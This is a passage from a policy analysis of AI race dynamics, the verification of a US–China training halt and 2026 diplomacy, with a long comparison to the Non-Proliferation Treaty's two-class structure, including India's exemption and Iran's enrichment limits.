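| h below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| h between the cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| h above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example, h is 0.9 and the leader is slightly ahead. If its rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of 1.5%. A treaty could help here simply by making restraint the expected behaviour.

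Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs, so it makes pacing easier to sustain. But if the safe level is far behind the leader's capability, the leader never stops, because it would lose too much growth by waiting and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. Ceilings far below present practice, such as MIRI's proposed 10^24 FLOP, may run into this problem.

Secrecy also makes pacing harder. Suppose each company sees its rival's models only six months after they exist, and the safe level rises at half the maximum speed. A company that cheats can then build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before anyone notices. Where pacing depends on the threat of renewed racing, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. A common limit should therefore apply to models inside the laboratory as well as those on sale.

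Fudenberg and Koh model companies that care only about profit. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but governments care about power too and may value a lead for its own sake.

### Why a common halt gets harder to police

A halt on training does not stop either country from accumulating chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) shows how this could undo an agreement even if both sides comply.

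In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, so the follower needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. Computing power meanwhile doubles every six months, so the longer both countries pause, the faster a secret project could reach the level at which the leader stopped.

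The leader needs to discover such a project in time to respond. In Gan's example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1.0. The follower is deterred if the chance of getting caught in time outweighs the extra gain, which requires

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Here m is the monthly rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret project, and w is the number of months available to respond. Each country loses 27m from monitoring, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement, so m cannot exceed about 0.056.

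| Months into the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Monitoring rate needed | Can the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after about nineteen months. If monitoring cost half as much, it could last almost 32 months, but at twice the cost it could not start. If the follower committed to matching the leader's safety research and inspectors checked that it did, the agreement would last about 25 months. In its "Plan A", the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a much longer pause by the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040.

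Agreements are even harder to sustain between near-equals. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement works at the original cost of monitoring. An agreement lasts less than eleven months if the follower expects 45% of the control over events both after an open race and under the agreement, and nearly 26 months if it expects 55%. A deal that gives the follower better prospects is easier to police because the follower has more to lose.

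The leader's threat to resume racing must also be credible. Gan's basic example assumes mild risks, but under the 80% chance of catastrophe that the wider model gives for a race, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until about month ten.

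Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the dates are not forecasts, but the mechanism applies more generally. A ceiling on capability lets the stock of chips keep growing, and only that growth shortens the time needed to catch up. A common halt should therefore also limit new computing capacity, or require inspections that get stricter every year.

Building the limit into the chips would not fully solve this. Aarne and Petrie note that when inspectors only check compliance, other states can respond to cheating with their own chips as soon as they discover it. When the chips themselves block forbidden work, a state that learns to unlock its own could pull ahead while its rivals' chips remain locked.

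### The United States and China in 2026

American AI models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to an estimate from this year that Finke cites. The race models above use different quantities. Nobody knows how to convert seven months into a chance of winning, and the time China would need to catch a halted leader depends on how it has been keeping up. In a simplified version of Gan's model with constant speeds, a follower that relied only on its own research would catch up in seven months, while one that got four fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas would take about fourteen.

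The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to begin new talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). Former American officials argued in that article that such talks would show Washington more of China's advances and vulnerabilities. In September, American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive.

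Xi Jinping then visited the United States. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency Xinhua, announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI alongside the incident channel, with the next round set for November. According to ABC News, the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. American officials had announced plans for the incident channel before the leaders met. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

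At the September summit, Xi publicly urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Donald Trump resisted curbs, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) notes that talks between the two countries went ahead even as Trump rejected guardrails. The two leaders still disagreed in November, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

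The understanding on military AI is the most specific commitment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that both leaders agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen describes the understanding more narrowly, as covering major military decisions. Like the dialogue and the incident channel, it treats both countries alike, but it doesn't limit how capable their models may become. Neither government has yet had to say whether it would accept the same limit on capability as the other.

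A leader that resists limits and a follower that calls for cooperation fit Aarne and Petrie's account better than Roussel and colleagues'. But this evidence is weak, because Xi's appeals commit China to little as long as they contain no numerical limit, and China is also courting other countries with open-source AI. China rejects a freeze on nuclear arsenals because it would make its inferiority permanent, and it might object to a freeze on AI for the same reason.

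### The laboratories' proposals

Some heads of leading American laboratories have gone further than their government. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who lead other American AI companies, soon voiced support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits.

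The proposal resembles the cooperative pattern in Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which the leader slows down and the follower catches up before both advance together. If only American companies slowed down, the United States would lose some or all of its seven-month lead, and nothing would oblige Chinese companies to stop once they caught up. Gan finds that some ways for the leader to slow down alone can increase the danger. In Gan's scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 80% in a race but 97% if only the leader accepts a monthly ceiling on risk, because the leader then spends longer at the most dangerous stage while the follower catches up.

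American officials would therefore want a Chinese commitment before accepting a slowdown, and China would want something in return for stopping behind or level with the United States. The United States could offer access to better chips, but that would make the agreement harder to police. In Gan's model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3, so giving it more chips would shorten that time. A share in the income or services from advanced AI would be a safer offer, since it would make losing the race less harmful to China without helping it restart the race.

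## Has unequal treatment weakened the non-proliferation treaty?

A government that accepts a lower limit than its rival may later resent the agreement. Critics of two-class treaties expect this resentment to weaken such treaties, as members with the lower limit leave, cheat or stop cooperating. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best available test, because it has divided its members into two classes since March 1970. If the critics are right, the states that complain most should be the ones that leave.

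### Who joined, who left and who built a bomb

The UN lists 191 parties to the treaty, only two fewer than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sets the same limit for everyone. The list includes North Korea because the other parties have never agreed whether its withdrawal was valid. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan never joined.

The treaty kept gaining members although its unequal terms stayed the same. Argentina and Brazil condemned it as discriminatory for decades, then joined in 1995 and 1998. By then, their military governments had ended and the two countries had begun inspecting each other's nuclear plants. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined in 1991.

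The treaty's original 25-year term ended in 1995, which gave the non-nuclear states their strongest bargaining position since 1968. Indonesia and several others wanted to renew it for 25 years at a time to keep that leverage. Most members preferred a permanent treaty, and the conference extended it indefinitely without a vote. In return, the nuclear powers promised to finish negotiating a test ban by 1996 and supported a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The test ban is still not in force, and no such zone exists in the Middle East. American diplomats lobbied hard for the extension, but members close to revolt would probably not have given up their leverage permanently.

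In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them now. His forecast may have been too high to begin with, since he was arguing for a test ban and many countries that could build a bomb had shown little interest in doing so.

Iraq, Libya and North Korea all ran secret weapons programmes while they were members of the treaty, and only North Korea succeeded. It joined in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not accept safeguards until 1992. Inspectors then found discrepancies in its plutonium declaration, and in 1993 it announced that it would leave. It suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, but left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Its government mainly blamed American threats and inspectors it accused of serving Washington, rather than slow disarmament by the nuclear powers.

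### Conferences that end without agreement

The parties review the treaty about every five years, and a final document needs consensus. They have agreed on one at four of eleven conferences.

| Year | Final document? | Main result or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | General support for the treaty |
| 1980 | No | Disarmament, especially a test ban |
| 1985 | Yes | The text recorded disagreement over a test ban |
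| 1990 | No | A test ban |
| 1995 | No | Members disagreed on disarmament but extended the treaty |
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen steps towards disarmament |
| 2005 | No | Earlier disarmament promises, Iran and the Middle East |
| 2010 | Yes | A 64-point action plan |
| 2015 | No | The proposed Middle East zone |
| 2022 | No | Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

Resentment over disarmament clearly contributed to the failures of the 1980 and 1990 review conferences, but the members made the treaty permanent in 1995. The three latest failures had other immediate causes. Goodman (2026) points out in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that each of these conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, and concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. The head of Russia's delegation told Kommersant that the actions of Israel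 and the United States were partly to blame for the 2026 failure.

Under a consensus rule, though, the last objection shows only what one or two governments cared about. The other members may have had complaints they were willing to set aside. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) finds that members remain divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

The non-nuclear states have good reason to complain about the nuclear states' record on disarmament. The thirteen disarmament steps agreed in 2000 included bringing the test ban into force and preserving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States left two years later. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to just over 12,000, but the president of the UN General Assembly expects it to grow again, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not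 Make Us Safer'* (2026).

### The treaty that bans nuclear weapons for everyone

After years of frustration with the review conferences, non-nuclear states negotiated their own treaty in 2017, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It forbids every party to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state may join if it accepts a plan to destroy its arsenal by a deadline, under verification. The vote to adopt the text was 122 to 1, with one abstention, but the nuclear-armed states did not take part.

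The ban treaty entered into force in 2021 and now has 75 parties and 26 further signatories, together about half of the states that could join. Its membership is growing, but it includes none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no country that relies on an ally's nuclear weapons, such as Japan or Germany. Many of its members already belonged to regional zones that ban nuclear weapons, so joining required little of them.

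Its first review conference ended on 4 December 2026. *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the parties challenged "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" and called on all other states to join. They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

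In 2017 the nuclear powers warned that the new Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons would undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty. So far no state has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in favour of the ban, and Article 3 of the ban obliges non-nuclear parties to keep the safeguards they already have. The states that resent the unequal treatment are organised, but they have expressed their resentment by accepting another ban on weapons they had already renounced.

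### India's exemption

Most of the treaty's inequality dates from 1968, but in 2008 supplier governments gave a new privilege to India, which is not a party to the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control body formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, had agreed in 1992 to sell reactors and fuel to states other than the five recognised nuclear powers only if the buyer put all its nuclear material under safeguards. The 2008 decision exempted India from this condition, which it could not have met without giving up its weapons programme.

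The United States wanted closer relations with India, partly to balance China, and asked the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its export rules. India offered to place 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on testing. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the governments that resisted, but the group's 45 members approved the exemption by consensus in September 2008.

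Critics argued that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for bombs. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, estimates that India's arsenal has since grown from perhaps 60 or 70 warheads to about 180. Pakistan's arsenal grew almost as fast without an exemption, so the imports may have made little difference.

India's exemption made the export rule harder to defend and enforce, but it did not cause members to abandon the treaty. A country that had refused the treaty and built nuclear weapons could now buy nearly everything that loyal members could, which gave those members strong reason for resentment. Yet none of them left, and two years later they agreed on the 2010 action plan. Pakistan asked for the same terms as India and did not get them, but China sold it reactors anyway, citing an older contract. China has also blocked India's application to join the suppliers' club,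 arguing that the group should first set criteria for every state outside the treaty.

### Iran's 3.67%

Iran, unlike India, received a stricter limit on uranium enrichment than other non-nuclear-weapon states. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, the type that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Power stations usually need 3 to 5%, while bombs generally use about 90%. The Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes, and Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil enrich uranium under safeguards.

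Iran hid its enrichment work for years, and in 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that it had broken its safeguards agreement. The UN Security Council demanded in 2006 that Iran stop enriching uranium. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, Iran instead agreed to cap enrichment at 3.67% in return for relief from sanctions.

The percentages give a misleading impression of how close uranium is to weapons grade, because most of the effort goes into the early stages. The standard formula for "separative work" gives the following shares, assuming that the leftover uranium still contains 0.3% uranium-235:

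| Enrichment level | Typical use | Work towards 90% already done |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | None |
| 3.67% | Power reactor fuel | 64% |
| 20% | Research reactors and medical isotopes | 90% |
| 60% | Little civilian use | 98% |

A cap on enrichment alone would have let Iran complete almost two thirds of the work on an unlimited amount of uranium. The deal therefore also limited its stockpile to 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. At 3.67% enrichment, that amount contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, well under the 25 kg that the Agency counts as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium.

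The deal's unequal treatment of Iran was meant to be temporary. The enrichment cap was to last fifteen years, and the text said that Iran would eventually be treated like any other non-nuclear member and that its terms set no precedent for other states. Dominican Republic Post's *Iran refutes UN chief’s claim that NPT caps enrichment* (2026), a republished Al Jazeera article, recounts that the Agency was still reporting that Iran was complying with the deal when Donald Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. In January 2020, after an American strike killed General Qassem Soleimani, it announced that it would no longer observe them. It reached 60% enrichment the following year.

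Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the Agency's board had again found Iran in breach, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. The Agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, 440.9 kg, dates from the day of the Israeli attack, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That amount would contain roughly 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors do not know where the stockpile is now. In late August 2025 Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect a month later.

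The United States and Israel began a new war on Iran on 28 February 2026. In June Washington and Tehran reached an interim deal under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (Associated Press, *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war*, 2026). The Agency would supervise the dilution, and the two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a permanent agreement (Today.az, *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival*, 2026), but did not reach one in that time. In September Iran said it was "irrational" to demand routine inspections while it was under attack (Iranian state media outlet Press TV, *Routine nuclear inspections 'impossible' amid aggression*, 2026).

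By December the dispute was again about the level of enrichment. On 5 December, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed that Iran reopen the Strait of Hormuz and that the United States accept Iranian enrichment up to the level "defined by the treaty", which he put at 3.75%. The Jerusalem Post's *Guterres says Iran-US war can end if Hormuz reopens* notes that the treaty defines no such level and that Washington has resisted any deal that lets Iran keep enriching. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna also rejected the figure, saying that no binding international instrument sets a 3% ceiling. Iran was right about the treaty, and although the proposal was in its favour, it would have made a temporary limit permanent.

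Qatar reported progress in the talks that same weekend, although fighting had intensified (Euronews, *Qatar reports progress in US-Iran talks at Doha Forum*, 2026). In March, Iranian lawmakers introduced a bill to leave the treaty, and in September they were considering an urgent version, but Iran remains a member.

Iran's conduct fits the resentment theory only partly. It accepted a lower limit than Japan's when the limit was temporary and came with a reward, and abandoned it after the United States stopped providing the reward. The present debate about leaving the treaty became serious after the attacks, and Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi complains, according to The Jerusalem Post, that the treaty failed to protect Iran. But fairness does affect what Iran will sign, since it has fought hard for a right to enrich uranium that has little commercial value to a country able to buy reactor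 fuel abroad. Iran may also have fought for that right to keep the option of building a bomb, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

### Does the treaty itself hold anyone back?

Knowing how much the treaty ever restrained its members would help in judging whether resentment has weakened it. Members pursue nuclear weapons less often than non-members, but that could be because states that want them don't join.

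Suppose 20 of 100 states want a bomb, and each of those 20 has a 40% chance of starting a programme whether or not it signs the treaty. The 80 states that don't want one all join, as do 4 of the 20. About 2% of the 84 members would then start a programme, compared with 40% of the 16 non-members. The treaty would look very effective even though it hadn't changed any state's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu addressed this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They used each state's record of joining other treaties to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower chance of pursuing nuclear weapons.

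This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but it is not conclusive. A government's general attitude to treaties may not reflect its private views on nuclear weapons. Only about a dozen states have seriously pursued these weapons since 1970, and almost every country is now a member of the treaty, which leaves few non-members for comparison.

American pressure may be another reason more states have not sought nuclear weapons. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that since the late 1970s the threat of American sanctions has deterred states that depend on the United States from starting weapons programmes. Sanctions often seem to fail because the states that go ahead despite the threat are those with the least to lose. The treaty may make this pressure more effective, because inspections produce evidence and a member that cheats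 is breaking a promise.

### Do slow disarmament and new duties go together?

If resentment of unequal treatment makes states less cooperative, they should cooperate more when the nuclear powers disarm. Matthew Kroenig tested a version of this prediction in *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016). He found no evidence that the size of the American arsenal over time was related to any of the outcomes he examined, including whether other states pursued nuclear weapons, whether they helped others to do so, and how they voted on proliferation in the Security Council.

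It is hard to isolate how cuts to the American stockpile, from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to about 3,700 in 2023, affected other states' nuclear choices. Every country saw the same American number each year, and the Cold War ended during the steepest cuts. Non-nuclear states may also care more about whether the nuclear powers intend to reach zero than about how many warheads they have. Jeffrey Knopf reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) and concluded that disarmament probably helps non-proliferation somewhat, but is not the main influence on other states' choices.

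The Additional Protocol is a more direct test. The Agency drew up this voluntary agreement in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme, to give inspectors more information and wider access. It places a new burden mainly on non-nuclear states, so members that resent unequal treatment could be expected to refuse it. But more than 140 states have brought it into force.

Brazil has refused to accept the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, it said it would accept no additions to the treaty until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, which is the reason critics of the two-class system would expect. Egypt links its refusal to Israel being outside the treaty. Yet Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa have accepted the protocol, although all five belong to the ban treaty and are among the strongest critics of the nuclear powers.

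Brazil and Egypt also have other motives. Brazil is developing a nuclear-powered submarine and protects the design of its centrifuges, while Egypt has a nuclear-armed neighbour. Resentment of unequal treatment may strengthen their objections to stricter checks, or it may only give them a respectable reason to cite. The refusals show that unequal treatment has prevented some inspections under the treaty, but most of the states that object to the inequality have still accepted stricter checks.

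### Threats and alliances

The main rival explanation is that governments decide whether to renounce nuclear weapons based on who threatens them and who will defend them. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way tested this in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), using data on more than 150 countries from 1945 to 2000. States that faced outside threats were more likely to move towards nuclear weapons, and those protected by a great power were less likely to. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber reached a similar conclusion about security guarantees in 2014.

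Individual states mostly fit this pattern too:

| State | Complaint about the treaty's inequality | Security position | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Strong | Rival China had the bomb; no formal guarantee | Stayed out |
| Pakistan | Mostly about India | Rival India was building a bomb | Stayed out |
| Israel | Little | Hostile neighbours; no formal guarantee | Stayed out |
| North Korea | Mostly about the United States and inspectors | Feared the United States and had lost Soviet support | Left |
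| West Germany and Japan | Strong in the 1960s | American guarantee | Joined and stayed |
| Mexico and Ireland | Strong | No nuclear-armed enemy | Joined and stayed |

Mexico and Ireland have complained about the treaty's unequal treatment for decades but remain members. Israel never joined, though it has complained little about the inequality. Pakistan said for years that it would sign if India did, even though both would have joined as non-nuclear-weapon states, which have fewer rights under the treaty. The threats a country faced therefore predict whether it joined and stayed much better than its complaints about fairness do.

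The table has too few cases to rule out a role for fairness, and security and status are sometimes inseparable. India objected to China's privileged position because it was unfair and because China had defeated India in a war in 1962. A two-class treaty can also create insecurity by leaving only one of two rivals armed.

If threats and alliances matter most in decisions to leave the treaty, the next member to leave may be one that the system has treated well. In polls, about 70% of South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. South Korea has a thriving nuclear industry and an American security guarantee, but it faces North Korea's arsenal and increasingly doubts the guarantee. Iran's parliament is discussing withdrawal after two rounds of bombing. Faster arsenal cuts by the five recognised nuclear powers would not solve either country's security problem.

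The same reasoning makes the nuclear record less reassuring for AI. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think rivals will not see an agreement as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived a similar objection partly because allies could rely on American warheads. An American promise to use superior AI to defend an ally would be harder to judge, since the ally could not easily tell how good the AI was or whether it would work. AI limits would also need frequent revision, whereas the nuclear treaty has not been amended in more than half a century. Resentful members have rarely left that treaty, but they have been able to refuse the Additional Protocol. If members of an AI treaty could likewise refuse each new threshold, the treaty could become useless even if none of them left.
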